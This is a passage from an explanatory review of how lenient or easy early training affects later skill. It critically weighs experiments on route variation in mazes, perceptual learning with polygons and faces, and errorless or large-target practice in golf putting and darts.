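The 2008 experiments compared players who had to vary their routes with players who did not. In all groups, the number of exits that counted fell from three to two to one during training. Exit-only players could take any route to those exits. Lag players also had to take a route that differed from their last one, later from their last two, and finally from their last five. Alternating players switched between the two requirements, first earning points at an exit by any route and then having to vary their routes to the same exit.

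| Experiment | Students and groups | Training | Later test | Players who had to vary, compared with exit-only players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30: lag, alternating, exit-only | 300 points | 100 points with six exits open and no lag rule | More varied, equally accurate |
| 2 | 45: two kinds of alternating, exit-only | 300 points | 250 points under the same loose rule | More varied, equally accurate |
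| 3 | 30: lag, alternating, exit-only | 150 points | 50 points in a smaller maze, then 50 in the original | More accurate in the smaller maze; in the original, clearly so only for lag players |
| 4 | 20: lag, exit-only | 600 points in a larger maze | 100 points under a loose rule, then 40 on new tasks | More varied throughout; more accurate on the new tasks |
| 5 | 20: lag, exit-only | 600 points in a larger maze | 100 points under a loose rule, then 6 for alternating between two exits | More varied throughout; more accurate on the new task |

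The exit-only players were more accurate during training in every experiment, unsurprisingly, since they had one fewer rule to follow. Their variation stayed lower when everyone played under the same rule. A player's variation at the end of training correlated with their variation at the end of the later test at 0.78 in Experiment 1 and 0.75 in Experiment 2. In Experiment 2, the lag rule had been gone for 250 points by then, so the players who had been required to vary were not varying only because they expected the rule to return.

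The equal accuracy in the first two experiments means very little, because the test accepted all six exits that had been rewarded during training, and 126 of the 128 routes lead to one of them. Someone pressing keys at random would succeed 98% of the time.

Exit-only players also did not stick to the last exit they had trained on. In Experiment 1, 70% tried other exits as soon as the test began, and 90% had done so by the end. In Experiments 4 and 5, all of them did. The lenient rule had left them with fewer different routes, but they still noticed that they could use other exits.

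The alternating players are the closest test of lenient beginnings, because each of their exits started with a lenient stretch of 25 points before the rule tightened. They ended up about as varied as lag players, who had the strict rule from the start. In Experiment 3 they were also more accurate than exit-only players in the smaller maze. A brief lenient stretch therefore did no detectable harm, though with about ten players per group, the experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

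Experiment 2 tested whether the alternating players' routes stayed varied only because their rules changed so often. Half of these players went through three pairs of rules twice instead of six different pairs, and their routes stayed just as varied.

### Were the lag players better learners or better practised?

Experiment 3 used the smaller maze, which had 32 routes of five presses each. Players first had to reach one exit by any route, then reach it by routes different from their last two (the lag rule). The exit-only players' accuracy fell when the lag rule began. But the lag and alternating players had already practised that rule, so their advantage could come from ordinary practice. Experiment 4 has the same weakness. Its maze had 1,024 routes of ten presses each, and after a half-hour break spent drawing patterns, players twice had to reach an exit and then vary their routes to it.

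Experiment 5 replaced those final tasks with one that was new to everyone. Players had to earn points alternately at exits B and D, starting with B, until they had three at each. Lag players were more accurate, especially towards the end, although Stokes and colleagues had thought they might do worse because they had learned to look for another route to the same exit. No player could say afterwards how to earn points. Stokes and colleagues conclude that lag players had become more sensitive to changes in the rules, and so had learned when to vary as well as how.

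The result could also have a simpler explanation that requires no special alertness. A player who habitually changes route after earning a point will sometimes reach the other exit by accident, while one who repeats the successful route never will. The test was also very short, with only six points to earn. In each of the last two experiments, the paper reports 20 students, which fits its statistics, but its counts of women and men add up to 30.

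This makes it hard to say how long the exit-only players' disadvantage would last. In Experiments 3 and 4, the lag rule was new to them, and they had only 10 or 25 points in which to learn it. Given another hundred points, they might have caught up, but only a longer strict test could show whether they would.

Stokes and colleagues also looked in their own data for the early window that the 2001 study had found. They correlated how much players varied in an early block of training with how much they varied at the end of the later test. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, using the second block in the first three experiments, the fifth in Experiment 4 and the third in Experiment 5. These correlations are weak evidence for a special period because they pool players who had to vary with players who never had to. That difference lasted throughout training, so many other blocks could have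 predicted the end just as well. None of the five experiments introduced the lag rule late, so the claim about timing rests on the 2001 study.

### Is variation itself learned?

Stokes's model assumes that reward can strengthen variation just as it strengthens a peck or a bar press. Variation may instead increase because a demanding rule produces many failures and animals vary more whenever rewards stop coming.

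Page and Neuringer tested this alternative by rewarding each pigeon in the same pattern under two conditions. The bird first earned food for varying its sequences of pecks, while a computer recorded which trials were rewarded. It later received food and time-outs in the same order, whatever it pecked. The birds varied significantly less in this second condition, so missed rewards alone could not explain the variation. Page and Neuringer also taught pigeons to vary their sequences when the keys were red and to repeat one fixed sequence when they were blue. After the colours were reversed, the birds switched to varying on blue and repeating on red.

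Nergaard (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accepts that animals vary more when their rewards depend on it, but suggests that reward acts only on particular sequences and that variation is a by-product. Under a lag rule, a sequence that has just been rewarded will not be rewarded again straight away. It weakens through extinction, the fading of a response that no longer brings reward, and other sequences take over until they fade in turn.

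Page and Neuringer's comparison doesn't rule this out. Both conditions withheld the same number of rewards, but the lag rule withheld them only for repeats, while the comparison condition could withhold them for any sequence.

The maze experiments are harder to explain this way, because repeated routes earned points again once the lag rule was removed. If only extinction of the latest route had kept players varying their routes, the lag players should then have stopped. A defender of Nergaard's account could reply that lag players kept more routes in use because they had earned points on many, while exit-only players had earned points on only a few.

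A new maze is a better test because its routes are different, so variation should carry over only if people learned to vary rather than just learning particular routes. In Experiments 4 and 5, the lag players remained more varied in an unfamiliar maze. In Experiment 3, the groups did not differ reliably in the new maze, although the paper's discussion says that the players who had to vary remained more varied. The evidence somewhat favours Stokes, but a fairly specific habit, such as changing the last press each time, could also carry over to a new maze.

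The two accounts lead to much the same advice for trainers. Both imply that rewarding repetition leaves learners with little else to try, and that learners need to earn rewards for alternatives before they will keep using them.

### Old responses that come back

A learner may retain a response that has disappeared during training. Psychologists infer this from resurgence, in which a previously rewarded response returns when the current one is no longer rewarded. An experimenter might first feed a rat for pressing a left lever, then feed it only for pressing a right lever until it stops pressing the left one. If pressing the right lever then stops producing food, the rat will typically start pressing the left one again. If the new training had erased the old response, the rat would have no reason to prefer the left lever to anything else in the chamber.

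Withholding reward also leaves much of the old pattern intact. Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) trained rats to make sequences of three responses on two levers and a key. Some rats earned food for one fixed sequence, some for varying their sequences, and some regardless of what they did. When the food stopped, all the rats responded less and less over four sessions. But their most common sequences stayed the most common, and the rarest came to make up only a slightly larger share of the total.

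Variation may resurge too. The website Behaviorist Book Club, in its summary of Nergaard's review, cites studies of pigeons and people in which trained variation faded without reward and later returned. The site takes this as a sign that reward acts on variation directly, whereas Nergaard holds that the extinction of particular sequences could account for it.

Because of resurgence, trainers have reason to worry about sloppy early forms even when the final performance looks clean. A rat that has learned to press precisely might go back to its rough early presses if precise ones stopped earning food, and a strict test in which precise presses keep earning food would never reveal this. Large jumps in the criterion are risky for the same reason. If the trainer suddenly demands far more precision than the rat can manage, its best current presses stop earning food, and older responses tend to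 return.

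## Starting with easy or hard examples in perceptual learning

The lever and maze experiments studied habits of movement, but a learner can also pick up a careless way of looking. Someone who has only had to tell a square from a star can do it at a glance, and may keep glancing when the shapes become nearly identical. Psychologists study this in experiments on perceptual learning, which is improvement through practice at telling sights or sounds apart. The experiments vary how similar the items are but keep the criterion fixed, so they test the effect of easy tasks, not of lenient criteria. They still provide the strongest evidence that undemanding early training leaves people with a coarse strategy, along with a good deal of evidence that an easy start helps.

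### The polygon experiments

In *Acquisition and Transfer of Skilled Performance* (1996), the psychologists Stephanie Doane, Alderton and colleagues asked people to judge whether two irregular polygons were the same or different, and varied the order in which people saw very similar and less similar pairs. Practice with very similar pairs eventually made people faster and more accurate, and they did better on new polygons.

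A second paper, *The role of processing strategies in the acquisition and transfer of a cognitive skill* (Doane, Sohn and Schreiber, 1999), looked at what people carried over to new shapes. Brou, Garrison and colleagues (2007) describe the design in *The Effect of Training Context on Fixations Made During Visual Discriminations*. One group spent 960 trials on very similar pairs, and another spent 960 trials on very different pairs. Both groups then judged very similar pairs of new polygons. The people who had started with the harder, similar pairs were more accurate, and they stayed more accurate for at least 1,900 more trials.

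Doane proposes that each group learned a method that suited its first task. Very different polygons differ almost everywhere, so viewers can tell them apart by overall shape or by a few corners picked at random. Very similar polygons may differ in only a few places, so viewers have to compare them point by point, and with practice they learn which points are worth checking. People who started with the easy task and kept their quick method would miss small differences in the new polygons.

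Some of the gap probably comes from ordinary practice, since only the hard starters had already judged very similar pairs. But if practice explained the whole gap, the easy starters should have nearly caught up over the next 1,900 trials. Doane and colleagues also report that people kept using their old strategy on the new polygons even when feedback showed that it wasn't working. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that failure makes a learner start searching for a strategy again.

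### Where the easy starters looked

Brou and colleagues, including Doane, repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and 71 students. Each trial showed a standard polygon on the left and either the same polygon or an altered one on the right. The hard group saw the three alterations closest to the standard, and the easy group saw the three furthest from it. The hard group was again more accurate on new polygons with small alterations, and the groups were about equally fast. Both groups got nearly all the identical pairs right, so the easy group's extra errors came from calling different polygons the same.

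The eye movements partly fit Doane's explanation. Early in training, the hard starters looked at more places when a polygon had more corners, as a point-by-point comparison requires. This tendency soon weakened, as it should if they were learning which corners mattered. On the new polygons, the two groups looked at equally many places, so the easy starters had adjusted to the harder task and weren't just glancing and answering. But they hadn't worked out where to look. As the polygons became more complex, the easy starters failed to concentrate on the right-hand one, the one that could differ from the standard. Their looks were also more even in length, while the hard starters looked much longer at some points than at others.

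They may also have learned that only a large difference counts as "different". Such a bias would normally raise a person's score on identical pairs, but those scores were already near 100% in both groups, so the experiment can't rule it out.

Two other experiments favour hard practice. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people learned to tell apart spiral dot patterns with either similar angles (35 and 55 degrees) or very different ones (10 and 80 degrees). After three sessions, both groups were better at judging the similar patterns, but the hard group had improved more. That isn't surprising, because the hard group had practised the test itself, while the easy group had been close to perfect on its own task since the first session. Popov and Reder (2020) gave people who knew no Chinese 12 hours of visual search training over four weeks. Similar distractors made the targets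 harder to find only temporarily, and could benefit learning.

### The easy-to-hard effect

Much older research points the other way. Pavlov found that dogs could learn a fine discrimination if they started with a coarse one. In 1952, Lawrence trained rats to tell two levels of brightness apart. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues report in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* that rats given 30 easy trials first did better on the hard problem than rats that had worked on it throughout. Psychologists call this the easy-to-hard effect, or transfer along a continuum, because the easy and hard items differ along the same dimension. They have since found it in pigeons and octopuses, and in people learning to classify faces, mammograms and birdsong.

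McLaren and Suret (2000), in *Transfer Along a Continuum*, showed this effect with faces. They morphed one face into a similar one in ten steps, giving a row of 11 faces. Students learned to press a different key for each face in a pair. Faces 3 and 9 made an easy pair, and faces 5 and 7 a hard one. Twenty students started with 40 trials on easy pairs, and another 20 started with 40 trials on hard pairs. Everyone then had 40 trials on hard pairs, followed by a test without feedback. The students who started with easy pairs were better at telling the hard faces apart, although they had had half as much practice on hard pairs.

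### Attention or representation

Easy items may help by showing learners what to pay attention to. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a listener who has to tell a tone of 1,000 Hz from one of 1,005 Hz without knowing whether pitch, loudness or length matters. If the first tones are 1,000 and 1,300 Hz, the listener notices at once that pitch matters and can then listen for smaller pitch differences.

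The alternative is that easy items change how the brain represents the stimuli, or which responses it links to those representations. Suppose many units in the brain each respond most strongly to one level of brightness and more weakly to nearby levels. Two similar greys activate mostly the same units, and training affects the most active units most, even though these don't help distinguish the greys. Training on black and white instead strengthens units towards either end of the range, which also respond somewhat differently to the two greys. In another version of this account, experience with easy items pushes the representations of neighbouring items apart, even without reward. McLaren and Suret found no support for that version, because people who only looked at the easy faces, without sorting them, gained no advantage.

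Reversals help to separate these accounts. Suppose an animal first gets food for choosing black over white, and then for choosing the lighter of two greys. If the easy stage only linked dark shades with food, those links now favour the wrong choice, and the easy start should do harm. If the animal learned to attend to brightness, that is still useful. *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (Edmunds, Wills and Milton, 2017) cites studies of pigeons (Mackintosh and Little, 1970) and people (Suret and McLaren, 2003) in which the easy start still helped after a reversal. Psychologists generally take this as support for the attention account. But representations that had become more distinct should also survive a reversal, since they don't depend on which item is correct. On either account, these learners learned more than a fixed response from the easy stage.

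A smaller experiment had a different outcome. In *Transposition and Generalization on an Artificial Dimension*, Locke, Suret and McLaren (2003) trained ten people to sort faces that were far apart in the row, then asked them to sort closer ones in the opposite direction. The participants failed to learn the new sorting, and their answers in the final test still followed the original sorting. But they had only 40 trials to learn the reversal, spread over four sets of faces, and the experiment had no comparison group that started with hard examples.

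### When the learner already knows what matters

If easy items help by directing attention, they shouldn't help someone who already knows what to look for. Pashler and Mozer tested this in seven experiments, reported in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* Their fading exaggerated the relevant difference and then shrank it, whereas Terrace had faded out colours to teach his pigeons about lines. One group practised at the difficulty of the final test throughout, and the other started with exaggerated differences. In most of the experiments, the computer widened the difference after an error and narrowed it after three correct answers in a row. Participants got no feedback on the final test.

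| What people judged | Did they know what mattered? | Effect of fading on final score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone | Yes | +2 |
| Length of a line | Yes | −3 |
| Length of a line, with fading on a fixed schedule | Yes | +1 |
| Horn height of cartoon demons | No | +20 |
| Horn height, with a larger difference | No | +31 |
| Horn height, as in the first demon experiment | Only from halfway through training | −6 |
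| Colour saturation of demons | Only that colour mattered | +10 |

Only the gains of 10 points or more are statistically reliable. The demons also varied in features such as eye size and brightness, which had nothing to do with the answer. In the first demon experiment, people who practised only with hard examples scored 49%, no better than guessing. Fading solved that problem, but so did telling people that horn height was what mattered. The advantage with colour saturation may not last, because the fading group's accuracy fell from 68% to 57% over the four blocks of the test.

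In the first three experiments, the fading groups spent most of their practice on easier items than those in the test, yet they did about as well as people who had practised at the test's difficulty all along. An easy start left no detectable habit of judging coarsely when people knew which single feature to judge.

But attention can't be the whole explanation. Wisniewski and colleagues trained people to classify rapidly rising sounds as fast or slow, and told them speed was what mattered. Each listener heard some sounds in a low pitch range and others in a high one. The difference in speed started large and shrank in one range, but was small throughout in the other. If the easy trials had only drawn attention to speed, both ranges should have benefited equally, but the 20 listeners in the first experiment did better in the range that had started easy. In a second experiment, 18 listeners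 showed the same advantage a day later in a different task.

Pashler and Mozer may have missed a benefit of this kind, because their 95% confidence interval for tone length ran from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 6.

The order of training also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment with birdsong, some of the same researchers found that people trained from easy to hard did best and people trained from hard to easy did worst. Both groups heard easy examples, so hearing them does not by itself explain the difference.

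### When a rough rule almost works

A difference between the polygon task and these tasks could explain the conflicting results. Making two horns differ more in height draws attention to the feature that the hard task depends on, but very different polygons let learners use a rough method that fails when the polygons are more alike.

Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration*, tested a similar situation by having people sort striped patches into two categories that depended on both the spacing and the tilt of the stripes. Someone who looked at only one feature could sort all of the easiest patches correctly, but only 80% of the intermediate ones and 60% of the hardest. One group trained from easy to hard, another from hard to easy and a third in random order. Everyone then took a test on all the patches.

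Hard starters scored about 14 percentage points higher than easy starters on the intermediate patches and about 15 points higher on the final test. In a second task, which people could solve with a verbal rule, all three orders worked equally well. Spiering and Ashby concluded that people try simple verbal rules first and drop them only when they fail. People who start with easy patches keep a one-feature rule because it works perfectly, while those who start with hard patches soon see it fail and switch to a gradual, non-verbal way of learning that combines both features.

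Spiering and Ashby's finding looks like a false positive. Edmunds and colleagues tried to reproduce it in four experiments and analysed data from 170 people. In the second block of training, when both groups saw the same patches or lines, the easy starters were between 1 and 4 points ahead, which could easily be chance. The results were roughly 11 to 20 times more likely if the order made no difference than if it had the reported effect. In the one experiment that repeated the whole procedure, the hard starters finished 5 points ahead, but this was inconclusive, and they had just practised the easy patches, which alone could have helped.

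Confusing feedback may have produced the original result. A high tone meant wrong and a low tone meant right, and a few people in the replications learned the categories but pressed the wrong keys throughout. The first replication had three such people among 20 easy starters, and Edmunds and colleagues excluded them. If each had scored 10% instead of 90%, including them would have lowered the group's average by 12 percentage points, nearly the size of the original effect. Spiering and Ashby's paper doesn't make clear whether they excluded such people.

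The replications also cast doubt on the idea that people couldn't put these categories into words, since nearly everyone who was asked described a rule. These descriptions weakly suggest that an easy start can leave a coarse strategy. Across three of the experiments, 14 of the 58 easy starters who described a strategy said they had used only one feature, compared with 5 of 60 hard starters. But the easy starters were not reliably less accurate, and the models that Edmunds and colleagues fitted to people's answers don't consistently show the same difference.

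The evidence for a lasting coarse strategy therefore comes mainly from the polygon experiments, and a replication by a team that didn't include Doane would strengthen it.

### What lenient marking would change

In the polygon experiments, calling two different polygons the same was always an error, no matter how similar they were. A lenient version would start with very similar pairs, accept "same" at first, and only later mark that answer wrong.

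The easy-to-hard effect gives little reason to expect that accepting wrong answers early in training will help. Easy examples with much taller horns help the learner notice that horns matter, but accepting wrong answers leaves the horns just as hard to notice and removes feedback that could have led the learner to them.

The harm is more likely to carry over to lenient criteria. People who started with easy examples could keep a rough method because it never failed during training, and a lenient criterion would let them keep it for the same reason. It might do more harm, because it would reward people for ignoring differences that they later had to report. Tightening the criterion would then reverse the correct answer for those pairs.

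One advantage of lenient marking over easy items is that learners see the hard items from the beginning. McLaren and Suret found borderline evidence that just looking at the hard faces beforehand helped people learn to tell them apart. People marked leniently might therefore learn some of the fine differences before their marks depend on them.

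## Golf putting with short putts, large targets and loose feedback

The perceptual experiments varied how hard the items were but not how answers were marked. Researchers in sport have varied the marking too, mostly with beginners who putt golf balls or throw darts. A coach can make the task easier for a new golfer by moving the ball closer to the hole, or use a lenient criterion by counting any ball that stops inside a large circle. The coach can also say nothing about small misses, which treats them as good enough but also gives the golfer less information, and that can have effects of its own.

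These methods may also help in different ways. A player can become more accurate, with putts landing closer to the target on average, or more consistent, with putts varying less. The player's skill may also decline less when they have something else to think about.

### Starting close to the hole

The best-known experiments on easy putts are in *The implicit benefit of learning without errors* (Maxwell, Masters and colleagues, 2001). In the first, 29 beginners putted from eight distances. One group started at the shortest and worked outwards, another started at the longest and worked inwards, and a third putted from the distances in random order. According to *Practice Conditions* (Keogh and Hume, 2012), a review of research on golf practice, the near-to-far group was more accurate than the others in tests on the same day. When everyone also had to count tones, the other two groups got worse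 and the near-to-far group did not.

The order of practice also determines which distance a player has practised most recently, and the near-to-far group had just finished with the longest putts. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing 55 beginners at 100 cm, a distance none of them had practised. One group took 50 putts from each of 25, 50 and 75 cm and missed 9.1% of them. The other took 50 from each of 175, 150 and 125 cm and missed 60.2%. In the test, the group that had practised at short distances did slightly better overall, although 100 cm was further than any putt it had practised. Counting tones again hurt performance only in the group that had missed often.

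A putt counts only if it drops, so the criterion was the same for everyone. But a short putt forgives a crooked stroke. If a ball drops whenever its centre crosses the hole, and its speed doesn't matter, then

largest error in direction = arctan(radius of hole / distance)

A hole 11.5 cm wide allows a directional error of up to 13 degrees from 25 cm, 6.6 degrees from 50 cm, 4.4 degrees from 75 cm and 3.3 degrees from 100 cm. A beginner who always putts 5 degrees to the left would hole everything from 50 cm and nothing from 75 cm. Moving the ball back in steps therefore tightens the tolerance, much as tolerance schedules for robots do. If the short early distances had left people with a crooked stroke, they should have putted badly at the longer test distance.

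Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2011) used a hole of that width in *Age effects shrink when motor learning is predominantly supported by nondeclarative, automatic memory processes*. Their sample was larger, with 48 people averaging 23.5 years old and 48 averaging 65. Half of each age group took 40 putts from each of four distances, 25, 50, 75 and 100 cm, and the other half did the same from 225, 200, 175 and 150 cm. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 cm, half of them while counting tones.

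| | Near-to-far group | Far-to-near group |
|---|---|---|
| Successful putts per 40 in practice, younger people | 35.0 | 20.6 |
| Successful putts per 40 in practice, older people | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Last practice block, both ages | 29.6 (from 100 cm) | 22.8 (from 150 cm) |
| Test from 125 cm, both ages | 26.9, about the same with and without tones | 26.5 without tones, 24.4 with tones |

Without the tones, the two groups were about equally accurate from 125 cm. The near-to-far group had putted from no further than 100 cm, where a putt can be 3.3 degrees off line and still go in. The other group's margin had never been more than 2.2 degrees. Easy practice hadn't made people's aim noticeably worse or better.

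All of these tests took place on the day of practice. They show that people can move from an easy distance to a harder one without trouble, but they can't show whether any effects last until the next week.

### The working-memory explanation

Maxwell and colleagues explain the tone-counting result by what people do after a miss. A beginner who leaves a putt short looks for a reason, decides to hit the next one harder, and checks whether that works. Each such hypothesis can become a rule that the player is able to put into words. Applying these rules and counting tones both use working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner who hardly ever misses has no reason to form hypotheses and learns to putt without thinking about the movement, which leaves working memory free for counting tones.

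The idea came from a 1992 experiment by Masters, in which some beginners called out random letters while they putted. They reported fewer rules about how to putt than beginners who practised without the letter task. A cash reward that depended on an expert's judgement later disrupted the putting of the people with more rules, but not of those who had called out letters. However, the letter-calling group also improved less during practice. Maxwell and colleagues suspected that people who learn without testing hypotheses absorb their misses as readily as their successes, and that a trainer should therefore keep misses rare.

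If the explanation is right, people who miss more should report more rules. They do, but the difference can be small. Chauvel and colleagues asked people to write down what they had done to improve their putting and counted only statements that linked an action to its result. The far-to-near group averaged 1.63 of these and the near-to-far group 1.15. A difference of about half a rule seems very small to explain a breakdown under load. Chauvel and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that short putts, unlike long ones, are easy enough to become automatic within a single session.

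Their evidence for the breakdown also has a weakness. The far-to-near players who would later count tones happened to make more putts in the last practice block than the others (24.2 against 21.5). Moving closer for the test raised the others to 26.5, while the tone counters stayed at 24.4. The tones therefore appear to have lowered their score by nearly five putts if one compares improvements, but by only about two if one compares test scores. Part of the larger difference could be due to the tone counters having been lucky in the last practice block. Chauvel and colleagues also analysed the two training groups separately, so they did not directly test whether the tones hurt one group more than the other.

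Lam, Maxwell and Masters measured mental load in another way. In *Probing the allocation of attention in implicit (motor) learning*, 36 beginners took eight blocks of 50 putts, moving either from 25 cm out to 200 cm or from 200 cm in to 25 cm, and reacted to occasional signals. Switching to unusual putters later affected both groups' putting equally, but the near-to-far group still reacted to the signals as fast as before, so their putting seemed to take up less attention.

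Older people may have more to gain from this, since working memory declines with age. Chauvel's older far-to-near players holed 5.7 fewer putts than the younger ones, averaged over the last practice block and the test. In the near-to-far group the gap was 1.8, too small to be statistically reliable. Among those who counted tones, older far-to-near players were 79% accurate and younger ones 89%. In the near-to-far group, the figures were 86% and 88%. The age groups scored similarly in practice partly because almost nobody misses from 25 cm, but at 100 and 125 cm players of both ages missed often enough for a large difference to show.

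### Does the easy start make better golfers?

Most later experiments have not found that near-to-far practice makes healthy adults more accurate. Poolton, Masters and Maxwell (2005) studied how an errorless start affects later performance in 35 young adults and found no difference between groups in successful putts, with an estimated effect of practically zero. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning*, published in 2026, nevertheless counts this experiment among those in which errorless learners coped better with a second task. If so, an errorless start can make a skill less demanding without making it more accurate.

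Keogh and Hume report that Lam's near-to-far group was significantly more accurate, but the 2026 review records a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). *Size Perception of a Sport Target as a Function of Practice Success Conditions* (Bianchi, Brillinger and Patterson, 2022) used the same eight distances to compare near-to-far practice, far-to-near practice and an order chosen by the players. It found no significant difference in putting success during practice or in the retention test. *The impact of practice condition on the perception of target size*, a conference abstract with a matching design, reports that players took 20 putts from each distance and were later tested at both 100 and 200 cm.

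The larger reviews differ mainly in how much weight they give to positive results from small trials. Barzyk and Gruber (2024), in *Motor learning in golf*, covered 52 randomised trials and judged errorless learning the best of the methods that vary how consciously people learn. But they found that more than half of the trials had too few people to detect the effects under study, and that most tested only novices on simple putts.

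The 2026 review covered 31 experiments on many kinds of movement. The table gives the combined estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. An estimate of 0.5 means that the average errorless learner was half a standard deviation ahead.

| | Success rate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.51 (−0.31 to 1.32) | 0.85 (0.12 to 1.59) |
| Young adults | −0.06 (−1.38 to 1.25) | 1.21 (−1.09 to 3.51) |
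| People with impairments | 0.80 (0.44 to 1.17) | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.47) |

A positive number favours errorless learning in both columns. Leaving out two studies with a high risk of bias cut the overall effect on error from 0.85 to 0.36, which was still reliable. For young adults, who make up most of the golf samples, the intervals are wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The review also left out all results from transfer tests and tests with a second task, so its results raise doubts about accuracy but don't address the claim that errorless learners' performance declines less under load.

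Opposite effects may also cancel out in an average. The review lists a 2017 putting experiment by Maxwell and others with 45 children. After errorless practice, children of high ability scored 50 and those of low ability scored 49. After practice with many errors, they scored 58 and 43. An easy start seems to have helped the less able children and held back the more able ones. The subgroups were small, so the result needs repeating, but it is consistent with the benefits of errorless practice for people with impairments.

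### Larger targets

*Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting* (Palmer, Chiviacowsky and Wulf, 2016) varied only which putts counted as good. Beginners all putted from 150 cm at the same target, which had two circles around it, one 14 cm across and one 7 cm. One group heard that a ball inside the large circle was a good putt, and the other that only a ball inside the small circle was. The next day, without the circles, the large-circle group putted more accurately from both 150 cm and 180 cm.

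Leniency had apparently improved accuracy under a standard that favoured neither group. Palmer and colleagues attribute this to confidence, since people who often succeed expect to do well. Two earlier experiments had suggested the same. In 2012, Trempe, Sabourin and Proteau had people steer a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand, and counted an attempt as a success either when the cursor touched the target or only when it covered the target completely. That year, Chiviacowsky, Wulf and Lewthwaite had people time a movement. They told some that a good attempt was within 30 milliseconds of the right moment, told others that it was within 4, and gave the rest no standard.

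Nicole Ong's group at the University of British Columbia found no such benefit in two later dart experiments, reported in *Manipulating target size influences perceptions of success* (Ong, Lohse and Hodges, 2015) and *Target Size Manipulations Affect Error-Processing Duration and Success Perceptions* (Ong, Hawke and Hodges, 2019). In Israel, Gal Ziv and colleagues ran two putting experiments modelled on Palmer's, with 45 people in each, and added a group with no circle.

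| Experiment | What counted as success | Later test | Accuracy in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trempe and colleagues, cursor | Touching or fully covering the target | Next day, strict rule for all | Lenient group better |
| Chiviacowsky and colleagues, timing | Within 30 ms, within 4 ms, or no standard | Next day | 4 ms group worse than both others |
| Palmer and colleagues, putting | Circle of 14 or 7 cm | Next day, no circles | Large-circle group better |
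| Ong and colleagues (2015), darts | Target with a radius of 16 or 7 cm | A week later, at the bullseye | No difference |
| Ong and colleagues (2019), darts | Horizontal band 10 or 2 cm high | Next day, at a line | No difference |
| Ziv and colleagues, putting, two experiments | Large circle, small circle or none | Two days later | No difference in retention; large-circle group better in transfer |

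None of these seven experiments found that the lenient group did worse, but it is much less certain that leniency helps. In the timing experiment, people with no standard did as well as those with the 30 ms standard, so the result is better described as harm from the 4 ms standard than as a benefit of the 30 ms one. Hardly anyone can time a movement to within 4 milliseconds, and people may have spent their practice trying to correct errors that were only random variation in their movements.

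Ong and colleagues point out a different problem with Palmer's result. The two groups already differed in the first block of practice, and somewhat in the test before it, so the large-circle group may have included better putters. The experiment had 34 people, according to Barzyk and Gruber. With about 17 in each group, the true difference would have to be about one standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is very large for a change in what people count as a good putt. Small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, and if journals prefer positive results, readers will see the overestimates.

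The same arithmetic weakens the negative results. Ong's experiments had 55 and 29 people, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. They make a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one. Ziv's pattern is also hard to dismiss entirely, since the large-circle group came out ahead on the changed task in both experiments, though it did no better on the practised task in either. In *Enhanced expectancies in golf putting*, a short article for general readers, Ziv says that a relatively large target "can do the trick", which is more confident than these mixed results allow.

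Ong and colleagues explain the lack of benefit by noting that dart throwers can see exactly how far they were from the centre, whatever counts as a hit. In the cursor and timing experiments, people depended more on the experimenter to tell them how they had done. This explanation is plausible for darts, but it would not explain why Palmer found a benefit and Ong did not, because golfers can normally see where the ball stops too. Ong and colleagues also wondered whether their first large target had been too easy to feel like an achievement, because people hit it 82% of the time. For the second experiment, they chose targets to bring success rates closer to those in the earlier studies, and again found no difference.

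If the benefit comes from confidence, a trainer may not need to relax the criterion. Barzyk and Gruber list two experiments, one with 30 children and one with 36 adults, that used a visual illusion to make the hole look larger or smaller. The groups who saw the larger-looking hole putted better a day or two later, although the illusion did not change the hole's actual size. These samples were also small.

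### What the lenient groups did differently

The first dart experiment also tests the working-memory explanation. The large-target group hit on 82% of throws and the small-target group on 32%, so the small-target group missed nearly four times as often. By the reasoning of the putting experiments, it should have formed more hypotheses. But the groups reported almost the same number of rules, 2.4 and 2.5, and counting tones a week later did not hurt one group's performance more than the other's. In the second experiment, the groups again did not differ in the number of rules or in performance under load.

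The two groups' darts landed equally far from the centre during practice. People may therefore start theorising because of the size of the miss they see, not because it is called a miss. Short putts reduce visible misses, whereas large targets only change which throws count as misses. This would explain why a protective effect under load appears in the putting experiments but not with darts, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

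The second dart experiment also recorded how people moved. Early in practice, the small-target group varied its shoulder movement more from throw to throw and took longer over each throw. The large-target group was steadier from the start. This is the loss of variation that could trap a learner when the standard rises, but here it was small and short-lived, and the two groups threw equally well the next day. (Ong and colleagues had excluded one person from the large-target group for not improving, which if anything should have flattered that group.)

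In the first experiment, Ong and colleagues told everyone that aiming for the centre was a good strategy, even though any hit would count. This instruction may have mattered a great deal, because it gave the large-target group an exact aim despite the lenient criterion. A learner who doesn't know where the centre is, or has no reason to aim for it, could settle on any spot inside the target.

None of these experiments tightened the criterion during practice. People went straight from the lenient rule to a short test, so the results show what they had learned by then but not how they would have responded to further training under a stricter rule.

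### Corrections only for large errors

In bandwidth feedback, a coach reports an error only when it falls outside a chosen band around the target. If a movement should take 200 milliseconds and the band is 10%, anyone within 20 milliseconds hears nothing and can assume that the attempt was good enough. Kirazci's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Learning Strategies to Mimic Knowledge of Results Manipulations* (1998), describes how Sherwood tested this in 1988 with a quick bend of the elbow. One group was told its error after every attempt, while groups with bands of 5% and 10% were told theirs after 55% and 31% of attempts, respectively.

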